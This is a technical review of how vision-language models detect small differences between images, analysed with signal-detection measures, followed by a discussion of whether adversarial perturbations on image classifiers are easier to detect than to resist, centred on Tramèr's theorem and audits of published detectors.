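Some of GPT-4o's errors are also too consistent to come from low sensitivity alone. When Kim and colleagues varied hue, its accuracy on magenta shapes approached 0%. A model that detected no difference and guessed would score about 25%, so GPT-4o must have been systematically choosing wrong answers.

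GPT-4o detects large differences in colour and size. In *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025) showed it grids of 49 items in which one differed in colour, size or orientation. It identified which feature differed with an F1 score of 89.2 out of 100, a measure that accounts for both missed and false answers. The paper's title refers mainly to photographs, where GPT-4o scored 47.6, but an object in the photographs could differ in several of seven features at once.

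### Counts, movements and sizes

GPT-4o's results on counting fit Weber's law quite well. When asked which of two images contained more shapes, with the numbers differing by one, it was right nearly 80% of the time with 5 shapes and close to 60% with ten or more, where guessing gives 50%. For an observer with a logarithmic scale and fixed noise, 80% accuracy implies a Weber fraction of about 0.16 when comparing 5 shapes with 6, and about 0.20 when comparing 5 with 4. Both are within the human range that Cacioli cites. With those Weber fractions, the observer would score 60% to 62% when comparing 15 shapes with 14 or 16. GPT-4o scored 59.4% on the benchmark's own questions, which use 10 to 20 shapes.

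Counting with occasional mistakes would produce a similar decline, because there are more chances to miscount a larger group. GPT-5-thinking scored 92.4% on the same questions, which would require a Weber fraction of about 0.03. People cannot judge numbers nearly that finely at a glance, so GPT-5-thinking more likely counts the shapes.

In more crowded scenes, GPT-4o was also worse at identifying which shape had appeared or disappeared. It was almost always right with four or fewer shapes but scored below 60% with more than 32. A ratio rule predicts this decline, because one shape is a quarter of a group of four but 3% of a group of 32. Any process that has to search through the shapes one by one would also get worse as shapes were added.

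When a shape moved, accuracy depended more on the distance relative to the shape's size than on the distance in pixels. A shift of 20 pixels moves a 20-pixel square completely off its old position, whereas a 100-pixel square still covers 80% of the area it covered before. This ratio effect is not Weber's law, because a position has no natural starting magnitude.

GPT-4o's ability to detect a change in size depended more on the size of the shape than on the percentage change, and the model was reliable only when large shapes changed substantially. Under Weber's law, a 20% enlargement should be equally easy to detect in small and large shapes. The amended law, ΔS = kS + c, where ΔS is the smallest detectable change and S is the size of the shape, could explain the difference. With k = 0.05 and c = 10 pixels, a 20-pixel shape has to change by 11 pixels, or 55%, and a 100-pixel shape by 15 pixels,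 or 15%. The constant c could come from the limited resolution of the image encoder, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

### Noise, texture and colour

*VDIFF-BENCH* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) tested 11 older and newer models on 1,756 questions about pairs of images. Each question offers one true difference, two false ones and the option that there is no difference. Six of the ten categories of difference concern content, such as an object's position or a word on a sign. The other four, which the researchers call low-level, are changes in whole-image colour, noise, texture and lighting.

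The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The bottom row shows what a program scored by using only the capitalisation and punctuation of the options.

| Model | Overall | Low-level | Whole-image colour | Noise | Texture | Lighting | Position | Motion | Local colour | Added or missing | Replaced or resized | Text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
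| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.6 | 90.0 | 86.4 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 91.3 | 94.7 | 75.1 | 94.5 | 92.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.2 | 88.8 | 93.9 | 100.0 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 84.2 | 94.9 | 95.9 | 73.6 | 97.5 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.8 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 100.0 | 83.1 | 90.8 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 92.9 | 79.6 | 92.5 | 89.1 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision | 87.7 | 84.8 | 91.8 | 97.3 | 76.8 | 76.9 | 86.1 | 95.7 | 94.7 | 72.6 | 97.5 | 92.3 |
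| GPT-5.4 | 84.4 | 85.1 | 83.7 | 100.0 | 83.1 | 76.4 | 83.5 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 61.7 | 91.5 | 86.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 84.2 | 82.8 | 82.3 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 73.8 | 80.4 | 97.1 | 93.5 | 64.2 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 67.3 | 40.7 | 87.1 | 5.3 | 15.3 | 55.9 | 75.9 | 96.4 | 89.4 | 68.7 | 83.9 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 57.5 | 57.8 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 | 81.9 | 82.9 | 44.8 | 74.9 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.0 | 33.3 | 21.8 | 45.3 | 8.5 | 55.4 | 59.5 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 53.2 | 71.4 | 83.3 |
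| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.9 | 16.0 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 44.6 | 56.3 | 84.8 | 85.3 | 52.7 | 73.9 | 66.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 35.8 | 8.7 | 1.4 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 18.5 | 43.7 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 32.8 | 46.2 | 52.5 |
| Text style only | 38.2 | 31.1 | 27.2 | 32.7 | 32.8 | 31.3 | 57.6 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 61.2 | 35.7 | 33.5 |

Kimi K2.5 answered 88.8% of the low-level questions correctly and Grok 4.3 answered 40.7%, although the two were much closer on most content changes. Kimi K3 did slightly worse than its predecessor, so newer models are not always more sensitive. The three lowest-scoring models, which are small at 7 to 8 billion parameters, chose "no difference" on 51% to 81% of the low-level questions.

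Most of these changes should be visible to people. The noise has a standard deviation of 15 brightness steps, just above the range that Jin and colleagues cite as the usual limit in models of human vision. The colour shifts are at most 12 steps per channel. But Wan and colleagues did not test people, and each kind of change covers only a narrow range of strengths, so the scores do not give detection thresholds.

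The scores for position and for added or missing objects are also hard to interpret, because text style alone was enough to score 57.6% and 61.2%, about as well as some of the models did with the images. Text style did not help with low-level changes.

### Missed differences and cautious answers

Every pair in this benchmark contains a change, so a model that chooses "no difference" may have either low sensitivity or a strict criterion.

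On the 150 noise questions, Grok 4.3 chose "no difference" 119 times. It chose one of the three descriptions on the other 31 and was right on 8, slightly fewer than the 10 expected from guessing. This suggests that Grok was insensitive to the noise. On whole-image colour, Qwen3-VL-8B chose "no difference" on 110 of 147 questions but was right on 32 of the other 37. It could clearly detect some of the colour shifts, and it may have detected others weakly without reporting them.

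A forced choice without the "no difference" option would settle this. Another solution is to include identical pairs, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *DiffSpot*, using screenshots of web pages. They changed one property of one element, such as its font size or the roundness of its corners, and checked that nothing else on the page moved. Their 3,900 changed pairs and 500 identical ones let us estimate d′ and the criterion for each model. The table gives both for the five models that found the most changes.

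| Model | Changes found | False alarms | d′ | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 1.6% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.4% | 12.8% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.4% | 8.6% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.2% | 0.4% | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.5% | 0.4% | 2.1 | 2.7 |

Kimi K2.5 found more changes than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, but only because it had a lower threshold for reporting one. The order of the top three by d′ is uncertain, because a false-alarm rate of 0.4% is two pairs out of 500. The d′ values understate how well the models detect that something has changed, since a model had to describe the right change to get credit.

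Zhang and colleagues emphasise that even the best model missed about three in five changes. With a d′ of 2, however, an observer who set the criterion midway between the two distributions would find 84% of changes and raise false alarms on 16% of identical pairs. Much of the shortfall could therefore come from a stricter criterion. Alternatively, the models may detect some changes easily and others not at all, which would also produce few hits and few false alarms. The results for individual properties give this some support. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 87% of changes in how rows of text were aligned, while the median model found only 4% of changes in line spacing.

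Larger changes to the same property were easier to find. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 60.5% of the largest changes and 22.7% of the smallest. Across properties, though, neither the number of changed pixels nor the distance between image embeddings predicted which changes models found.

The lack of identical pairs also complicates a result in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025). Models were shown a picture of an animal beside a copy with an extra leg and asked whether both had the same number of legs. They correctly answered "no" 11.76% of the time. The paper compares this with 50% for random guessing, but a model that detected nothing and always answered "yes" would score 0%. The result shows a strong bias toward "yes", which could hide some sensitivity to the extra leg.

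### Contrast sensitivity and the wording of the question

*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* tested eight open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on random noise filtered to a chosen fineness. The models answered whether they could see a pattern at 160 levels of contrast, and the threshold was the contrast at which they answered "yes" half the time. Sensitivity is 1 divided by this threshold. People are more sensitive to patterns of medium fineness than to very coarse or very fine ones.

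No model matched the human curve in both shape and height. Qwen2.5-VL-3B came closest in shape, with a correlation of 0.86, but its typical (root-mean-square) distance from the human curve was 131.6 units of sensitivity. Three other models had distances between 130.6 and 131.6. The distances could be this similar because all four models were far less sensitive than people at almost every level of fineness, which would make each distance depend almost entirely on the height of the human curve.

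The researchers asked each question in 25 ways. The wording affected the InternVL2.5 models most and LLaVA-1.5 least, as measured by how often a model's answers disagreed. It is unclear from this measure how far the thresholds moved. Some disagreement is reasonable, because the wordings do not all mean the same thing. A person looking at faint speckles could truthfully answer "yes" to "Is there a noise on the image?" and "no" to "Is there a design on the image?". Consistent answers are not necessarily a good sign, since a model that always answered "yes" would be perfectly consistent.

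The curves seem to reflect vision as well as language. The researchers tested two InternVL3 models on photographs after adding noise at one level of fineness at a time, or removing the detail at that level, while keeping the total change to the pixels constant. Accuracy in classifying the photographs fell most at the levels where the models had been most sensitive to patterns, which a tendency to answer "yes" would not predict by itself.

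### Losses in the image encoder

An encoder can lose a difference between images before it reaches the language model. One possible cause is shrinking. If a model reduces a photograph to a quarter of its width and height by averaging each block of 16 pixels into one, noise of 15 brightness steps that varies independently from pixel to pixel falls to less than 4, and a blur 3 pixels wide becomes less than 1 pixel wide. But a colour shift of 12 steps across the whole image stays at 12.

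Shrinking could partly explain Grok 4.3's scores, since the model failed on noise and texture but got 87.1% on whole-image colour. However, shrinking would also preserve changes in lighting, and Grok scored only 55.9% on those. Nor does shrinking explain why InternVL3.5-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B missed nearly all the colour shifts. Testing the models on enlarged crops of the same photographs would show how much of the loss comes from resolution.

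Chen and colleagues compared encoders directly and found that some produce very similar vectors for a photograph at different levels of contrast. The difference may still be recoverable, because even a cosine similarity of 0.99 leaves an angle of 8° between two vectors, which later layers could amplify. The same study tested two versions of InternVL2.5 that use the same type of encoder. Over the highest range of contrast levels, the version with 78 billion parameters reported a difference 37% of the time, and the version with 38 billion did so 58% of the time. This is evidence that their language models differ in sensitivity, in their criterion for reporting a difference, or in both.

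*STATUS Bench* (2025) traced how differences between images pass through Qwen2.5-VL, using pairs that show an object in two states. A common error was to give both images the same label. In 73.76% of test cases, though, the model preserved the difference up to the last layer before it converts activations into word scores. Those scores can also differ between the images without changing the answer. If "open" scores 5 for one image and 4 for the other, and "closed" scores 3 for both, the model answers "open" both times.

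### Differences without a name

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, propose that models compare images largely by naming what is in them. In their task, a label marks an item in one image, and the model must find the matching item among four in another. Some items have familiar names, such as a bicycle pedal, a star or a celebrity. Others lack them, such as the joint between two tubes of a bicycle frame, a random squiggle or the face of an invented person.

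The researchers also tested whether the model's activations contained the answer. At each layer, they compared the activations for the marked item with those for the four options and chose the most similar option. The table gives the percentage correct for Qwen3-VL-8B, with the best layer in the last column.

| Items | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | Similarity of activations |
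| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object parts with a name | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Object parts without a name | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Familiar shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Celebrities | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Invented people | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

For squiggles, the model's activations indicated the right answer 86.1% of the time, but the model gave that answer only 57.1% of the time. Written reasoning made the answers worse, apparently because the model compared inaccurate descriptions of the squiggles. The activation test had an advantage because the researchers supplied the items' locations. But the model found familiar shapes in the same layout almost perfectly, so locating the items was not its main difficulty.

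Part of the problem is in the representation. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points for immediate answers and by 14 for the activation test when the images showed squiggles instead of familiar shapes. About a third of the drop was therefore already present in the activations, at least as far as this simple test could measure.

Shahgir and colleagues also translated the activations at each layer of Gemma3-12B into the nearest word. For a star, the words were unrelated at first, then became "triangle" and "pointed", and finally "star". For a squiggle, one of the words was "legs".

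Squiggles differ by more than a just-noticeable amount, so this experiment does not measure thresholds. The explanation can still apply to small differences, because a red square that becomes 5% lighter is still a red square. If a model compares names, it should do much better when the change also alters the name. Kim and colleagues report results for both cases. In some photographs, they changed an object's colour to a similar one with a different name, such as red to orange. The drawn shapes changed only slightly in lightness or size, so their names stayed the same. Guessing gives 25% in both columns.

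| Model | New colour name in a photograph | Slight change to a drawn shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 31.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.1 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.2 | 33.4 |
| GPT-5-main | 82.5 | 66.0 |
| o3 | 84.2 | 81.1 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 86.0 | 84.4 |

The first three models fit the prediction, but the size of the change could also explain their results, because a change from red to orange is larger than a slight change in lightness. The gap almost disappears for o3 and GPT-5-thinking, so any dependence on names is not a fixed property of vision-language models.

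### Training models to compare

If missing names cause the errors, teaching a model names should help. Shahgir and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B to name individual squiggles, without training it to compare images. Its accuracy at matching squiggles rose from 29.0% to 62.8% with random strings as names, 70.2% with human names and 86.0% with the names of ordinary objects. Because 86.0% is higher than the 74.2% the activation test reached before training, the training may also have improved the model's representation of the squiggles.

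Training the model directly on the comparison worked better. After training on 1,000 pairs of images, the same model matched new squiggles 98.7% of the time. Its accuracy also rose from 34.2% to 99.4% on small mazes, a kind of shape it had not seen in training, and from 24.0% to 62.8% on the largest ones. It could not have learned names for these mazes, so it must have learned a more general way of comparing shapes.

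In *Same or Not?* (2025), Marsili, Mehta and colleagues trained models on 561,000 pairs of photographs of household objects, rewarding them for correctly answering whether both images showed the same object. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average accuracy on six sets of test images rose from 53.0% to 67.0%, with large gains on birds, other animals and plants. A 1-billion-parameter InternVL model gained only 2.9 points. In an experiment with 250,000 training pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 63.1% when the different objects in the pairs looked alike and 58.6% when they were chosen at random. Ordinary training data may therefore be part of the problem, since models trained on it are seldom rewarded for noticing small differences.

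The training changed the whole model, including the encoder. To see whether the encoder had improved, Marsili and colleagues trained simple classifiers on its output. The classifiers' accuracy at recognising cat and dog breeds rose from 75.0% to 79.1%, so some of the gain probably came from better encoding. For bird species it rose only from 72.3% to 72.4%, while the model's own accuracy on questions about birds rose from 60.7% to 75.1%. On birds, at least, the training seems to have taught the model to use differences its encoder already represented.

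Some of the improvement could also come from a better criterion, the threshold for answering "yes". The correct answer to half of the questions about pairs is "yes", so a model that nearly always gives the same answer scores about 50% however sensitive it is. On pairs of retail products, Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved from 54.5% to 79.9%. An observer with a d′ of 1.7 would score about 55% if its criterion were so strict that it answered "yes" to only a tenth of the matching pairs, and about 80% with an unbiased criterion and the same sensitivity. Separate scores for matching and non-matching pairs would show how much of the gain came from sensitivity.

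## Whether adversarial perturbations are easier to detect than to resist

Unlike a vision-language model comparing two pictures, an image classifier under attack receives only one image, which may contain an adversarial perturbation. Training classifiers to label perturbed images correctly has proved hard, so many researchers have tried to build detectors instead. A detector is a classifier that can also reject an image as tampered with.

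Detecting an adversarial perturbation looks easier than classifying the perturbed image correctly, because a detector can flag the image without working out what it showed before the attack. An attack also shifts thousands of pixel values in a coordinated way, which should leave a trace.

### A perturbation known in advance

The case for detection is strongest when the observer knows exactly what to look for. Suppose the observer knows the original image x and the perturbation δ, and every pixel value carries independent bell-curve noise of width σ. The received image y is either x plus noise or x + δ plus noise. The best strategy is to multiply each difference y − x by the matching value of δ and add up the products. This sum averages 0 for an untouched image and ‖δ‖² for a tampered one, where ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In both cases the noise makes the sum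 vary by σ‖δ‖, so the observer's sensitivity is

d′ = ‖δ‖²/(σ‖δ‖) = ‖δ‖/σ

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Changing each by 8/255 gives a ‖δ‖ of (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74, and with noise of 0.1 the d′ is about 17. An observer with a criterion halfway between the two averages would make less than one mistake in 10¹⁷ images. The noise is more than three times as large as the change to any single value, so one value alone gives a d′ of only 0.31, but pooling all 3,072 multiplies that by √3,072, or about 55. An attacker gains the same factor by matching the signs of the changes to a network's weights.

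Much of this advantage disappears if the observer knows the size of the changes but not their signs. The observer can then only square the differences and add them up. The perturbation raises this sum by ‖δ‖², while the noise makes it vary by σ²√(2n) for an image with n values, so

d′ ≈ ‖δ‖²/(σ²√(2n))

| Change to each value | d′ if the pattern is known | d′ if only the size is known |
| --- | --- | --- |
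| 8/255 | 17.4 | 3.9 |
| 4/255 | 8.7 | 1.0 |
| 2/255 | 4.3 | 0.24 |
| 1/255 | 2.2 | 0.06 |

Halving the perturbation halves d′ for a known pattern but quarters it for an unknown one. At 2/255, an observer who knows the pattern would almost never be wrong in a forced choice, while one who knows only the perturbation's size would do little better than chance.

A working detector doesn't have the original image either, so the ordinary variation among photographs acts as extra noise. If photographs typically varied by 1 along the direction of δ, adding up the same products without subtracting the original would give a d′ of 1.7 instead of 17.

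The biggest change comes when the attacker chooses the perturbation after the defender has fixed the detector. The detector is then only as good as its lowest d′ among all the perturbations that would fool the classifier. If it looks for a single pattern, its d′ is 0 for any change at right angles to that pattern, and in a CIFAR-10 image 3,071 of the 3,072 independent directions are at right angles to it. Avoiding the pattern can also require only a slightly larger perturbation. If the most efficient perturbation against a linear classifier lies at 60° to the pattern, an equally effective one at right angles to the pattern is only 15% longer.

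### Ten detectors that failed

Some detectors are second networks trained on natural and tampered images. Others measure how far an image's activations lie from those of clean images, or how confident the classifier is in its answer. Still others blur, shift or add noise to the image and check whether the network's response changes more than expected. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) also describes PIP, a detector for vision-language models that examines the model's pattern of attention when it is given irrelevant questions about an image.

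Carlini and Wagner (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and found all of them unreliable. Six were much less effective than their developers had believed, even against attacks not designed to evade them. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

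One of the ten gave a classifier an extra class for tampered images. On handwritten digits, it flagged 98.5% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Attacks designed to evade it succeeded every time, and their average perturbation was only 10% larger (2.26 instead of 2.05), a small increase of the kind the geometry above suggests. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained this way did badly even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Catching 70% of tampered images meant also flagging 40% of clean ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8.

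### Tramèr's theorem

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a good enough detector can be turned into a robust classifier. The failure of ten detectors doesn't settle whether another would work, but this proof gives a general reason to doubt it.

The proof depends on different definitions of "robust" for detectors and classifiers. A detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Requiring a correct label for x rules out a detector that rejects everything. A classifier cannot reject, so it is robust on x at distance ε only if it labels every image within ε of x correctly.

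Take any detector and build a classifier that handles an input z as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker has changed x into z by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts z, the label it gives z must be correct, because z is within ε of x.

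If the detector rejects z, the search will find an image that the detector accepts, because x is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different image, w, but w is at most ε/2 from z and so at most ε from x. The detector is robust at that distance and accepted w, so it must have labelled w correctly. The new classifier is therefore right in every case. A detector that is robust on 90% of images at 8/255 yields a classifier that is robust on at least 90% of images at 4/255.

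Error-correcting codes work in the same way. Suppose a sender transmits each 0 as 000 and each 1 as 111. Turning one codeword into the other takes three flipped bits, so a receiver can detect any one or two flips. If at most one bit has flipped, the receiver can correct the error by choosing the nearest codeword, reading 010 as 000, for example. In Tramèr's comparison, clean images are the codewords and a tampered image is a garbled message. Rejecting the image is like detecting the error, and classifying it correctly is like correcting the error. Correction can handle about half as many errors as detection.

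The theorem also has a converse. A classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 yields a detector, which runs the classifier on z and then searches all images within ε/2 of z for one with a different label. If it finds one, it rejects z. Otherwise it outputs the classifier's label for z.

If the classifier is robust on x, the search around x finds no other label, so the detector labels x correctly. Now suppose an attacker moves x to z with a change of up to ε, and the detector accepts z. Every image within ε/2 of z must then have the same label as z. The point midway between x and z is one of these images, and it is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier gives it the correct label. The label of z is therefore correct too. (Tramèr states this result for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a midpoint. The usual pixel distances provide one, though some other measures don't.)

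The classifier built from a detector is at least as accurate on clean images as the detector. The detector built from a classifier, however, rejects every clean image on which the classifier is correct but not robust, so its accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

### Whether computing power is the obstacle

Nobody could run either construction exactly, because there are too many images to search. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to four brightness steps in either direction, there are about 9³⁰⁷², or 10²⁹³¹, possible images. Faster search methods exist, but they can miss the image they are meant to find.

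The theorem shows that a robust detector would give us a classifier that is robust at half the distance and needs no extra training data but is extremely slow, so it doesn't prove that detection is hard. The result is surprising only if slow robust classifiers are about as hard to build as fast ones.

Tramèr argues that they probably are, because data seems to limit robustness more than computing power does. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, and the errors occur on new ones. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that for one artificial task, robust classification needs more examples however much computation is available. The slow classifier also uses its extra computation only when it labels an image, which Tramèr presumes is less useful than unlimited computation during training.

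The argument is plausible but somewhat weaker than it was. The record-holding classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 500 million samples, about seven-eighths of them made by image generators. If the generators learned only from CIFAR-10, this in effect turned computing power into data. But the gain came during training, so it is not evidence that an enormous search during labelling would help.

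### The audit of published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For each one, he added the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary labelling errors, and subtracted the total from 100% to get a minimum for the claimed robust accuracy. He then compared this with the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at half the distance. One CIFAR-10 detector had 20% false alarms, 5% labelling errors and up to 19% missed attacks for perturbations of up to ‖δ‖ = 4. These rates imply that a slow classifier exists with at least 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best known classifier had 10%.

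Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known. Tramèr describes the implied robustness as far beyond the state of the art, which is fair for most of them, but two of the margins were small (43% against 36%, and 7% against 5%). None of the 14 papers presented its detector as a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr attributes the strong results mainly to the fact that most of the papers tested only fixed attacks. One other test allowed perturbations larger than the average distance from a handwritten digit to the nearest example of a different digit, so an attacker could replace a 3 with an 8.

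Classifiers have improved since the audit. Tramèr's main comparison used a 2021 family of models with about 79% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, measures accuracy at 8/255, where the family's best model trained without outside data scores 64.6%. Bartoldson and colleagues' model leads the ranking with 73.7% and labels 93.7% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy at 4/255 must lie between these two figures, since any attack allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. If its accuracy declines as perturbations grow in the same way as the 2021 family's, it scores about 86% at 4/255.

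A detector's claimed accuracy must therefore be higher than before to look suspicious. A claim of 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 was 11 percentage points above the comparison in 2021 and is about 4 points above it now. The table applies the current figures to the four detectors in the audit that had a limit on the change to each CIFAR-10 value.

| Detector's limit | Robust accuracy implied by its results | Best classifier at half the limit, 2021 | Current top classifier at half the limit |
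| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% | at most 93.7% |
| 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% | 73.7% to 93.7% |
| 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% | at most 73.7% |
| 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% | at most 73.7% |

Even after the progress made since 2021, the first, third and fourth detectors would still imply a record, and the second would not.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 73.7% model in first place, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, all published between 2018 and 2024. Better classifiers may exist that nobody has submitted. Adapted attacks matter for classifiers as well as detectors. The second-placed entry scores 75.3% on the standard set of attacks, which would put it first, but 73.1% on attacks adjusted to its design.

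Bartoldson and colleagues report that 727 of the top model's 2,629 errors were on attacked images that no longer fit their original labels. In 39% of those 727, most of the human judges made the same mistake as the model. A detector could in principle reject such an image, but it would have to find traces of tampering in a picture that looks like an ordinary example of another class.

### Attacks that ignore the detector

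Tramèr's theorem is about the worst possible perturbation. It doesn't apply to a detector that catches only attackers who don't know about the detector or can't adapt to it, and such a detector can still be useful.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far built a detector for models like CLIP, which score how well an image matches a piece of text. The detector compares each image with 70 general prompts covering animals, vehicles, food and four other categories. It reduces the scores to 43 numbers, including how much they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred, and a small network then classifies the image as clean or tampered. The table gives the area under the ROC curve on CIFAR-10, which is the percentage of the time the detector would correctly pick the tampered image when given one clean and one tampered image.

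| Type of attack | Detector trained on the same attack | Detector trained on gradient attacks | Attack adapted to the detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated gradient steps | 98.9 | 98.9 | 82.4 |
| Search for a small effective change | 99.6 | 90.4 | 78.6 |
| Warping the image | 99.9 | 96.6 | 76.9 |

For gradient attacks, the fall from 98.9% to 82.4% corresponds to a drop in d′ from about 3.2 to 1.3. The adapted attacks came from a separate experiment with its own sample sizes, so adaptation may not account for the whole drop. But a stronger adapted attack could lower the scores further.

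With a d′ of 1.3 and an unbiased criterion, the detector would miss about 26% of attacks and raise false alarms on 26% of clean images. Adding up these errors by Tramèr's method implies a robust accuracy below 50%, which is well within what classifiers already achieve. The adapted results are therefore believable, unlike many earlier claims.

The high scores against fixed attacks partly reflect how conspicuous those attacks are. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tried a detector that uses only the classifier's confidence. With one of the three models, it scored at least 99.4% on all five attacks and beat the 43-number detector on four of them. On another collection, STL-10, the same method scored only 63% to 88%. The gradient attacks also made changes of about 8 to 10 brightness steps per value, enough for most people to see.

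Even a detector that works well on fixed attacks may not be adequate if attacks are rare. In one test, a detector caught 92.9% of tampered images and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. If one image in 1,000 were tampered with, fewer than 2% of the images it flagged would be real attacks.

### Testing images in batches

A defender who can wait for several images can also test them as a batch, which the theorem doesn't cover. Tramèr's construction runs the detector on one image at a time, whereas a batch test gives only one result for the whole batch.

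Weak evidence from individual images can become strong when pooled. If each image gives independent evidence with a d′ of 0.8, averaging over m images gives a d′ of 0.8√m, which is 2.5 for 10 images and 5.7 for 50.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) developed a test of this kind in *USAD*. It checks whether a batch of incoming images differs from a set of known clean ones in how widely the network's activations spread across the batch and in how they vary when random noise is added to each image. To set the threshold, the test shuffles the two sets together many times and calculates how large a difference arises by chance. This holds false alarms to about 5% of clean batches.

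The table shows how often the test flagged batches of CIFAR-10 images that an attacker had changed by up to 4/255. In the last two columns, the attacker also tried to evade that row's measure.

| Measure | 10 images, ordinary attack | 10 images, adapted attack | 50 images, adapted attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of activations | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise | 48.6% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
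| Both combined | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

The spread of activations was the best single measure for detecting ordinary attacks but the worst for detecting adapted ones on 10 images. Anyone comparing the measures only on ordinary attacks would therefore have chosen the more fragile of the two. Attackers found it harder to evade both measures at once than either alone.

These results are consistent with Tramèr's. Detecting 81.8% of attacked batches with 5% false alarms corresponds to a d′ of about 2.6. If the evidence from the 10 images averages, each image contributes a d′ of about 0.8. Testing images one at a time at the same false-alarm rate, a detector with that d′ would find only about a fifth of the tampered ones.

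Batch testing is weaker when clean images dilute the tampered ones. The combined test always flagged a batch of 10 tampered images, but only 35% of the time when those 10 were mixed with 40 clean ones. For a simple average, adding the clean images cuts the signal to a fifth while the noise falls only by a factor of √5, so d′ drops by more than half. An attacker who needs only one success can hide a single tampered image among thousands of ordinary ones. The test also reacts to harmless differences between batches, such as a change of camera, if they affect the same measures.

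A defender can also adjust the model using the inputs waiting to be classified, a method called transduction. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) reports that earlier attempts to gain robustness from transduction or rejection had mixed results, but that a method combining the two works in practice. Tramèr's proof assumes a detector that does not change between inputs, so it does not directly apply to a model that keeps adjusting.

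### Fast detectors and the size of the perturbation

The theorem also allows for fast detectors that are robust at twice the distance of the best classifiers. Results from certified methods, which come with a proof that no perturbation within the limit can succeed, suggest that this is achievable. Tramèr compared a certified classifier that was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255 with a fast certified detector that was robust on 37% at 8/255. At double those distances, the figures were 33% and 32%. Detection at a given distance was thus almost exactly as hard as classification at half that distance. The doubling could be valuable in practice because people are more likely to notice a change of 8/255 than one of 4/255.

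Certified detectors guarantee to catch attacks of a given size, but they also reject some clean images. Suppose a classifier's top score leads the next by m, and this lead can change by at most L for each unit of change to the image. A perturbation smaller than m/L then cannot alter the label. With a lead of 2 and an L of 5, for example, no change smaller than 0.4 can alter it. A detector can guarantee to catch every attack of size ε by rejecting all images with a lead below Lε, but it then also rejects clean images that are hard to classify, and it rejects more of them as ε grows.

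*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports detectors that catch nearly all attacks but can also flag many clean images. On handwritten digits, they caught every attack at all the sizes tested. False alarms stayed below 3% for ‖δ‖ up to 0.2, but reached about 17% at 1.0 and 80% at 3.0. On ImageNet, the detectors caught at least 98.8% of attacks, but flagged up to 55% of clean images at 1.0. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, changes each value by only two-thirds of a brightness step.

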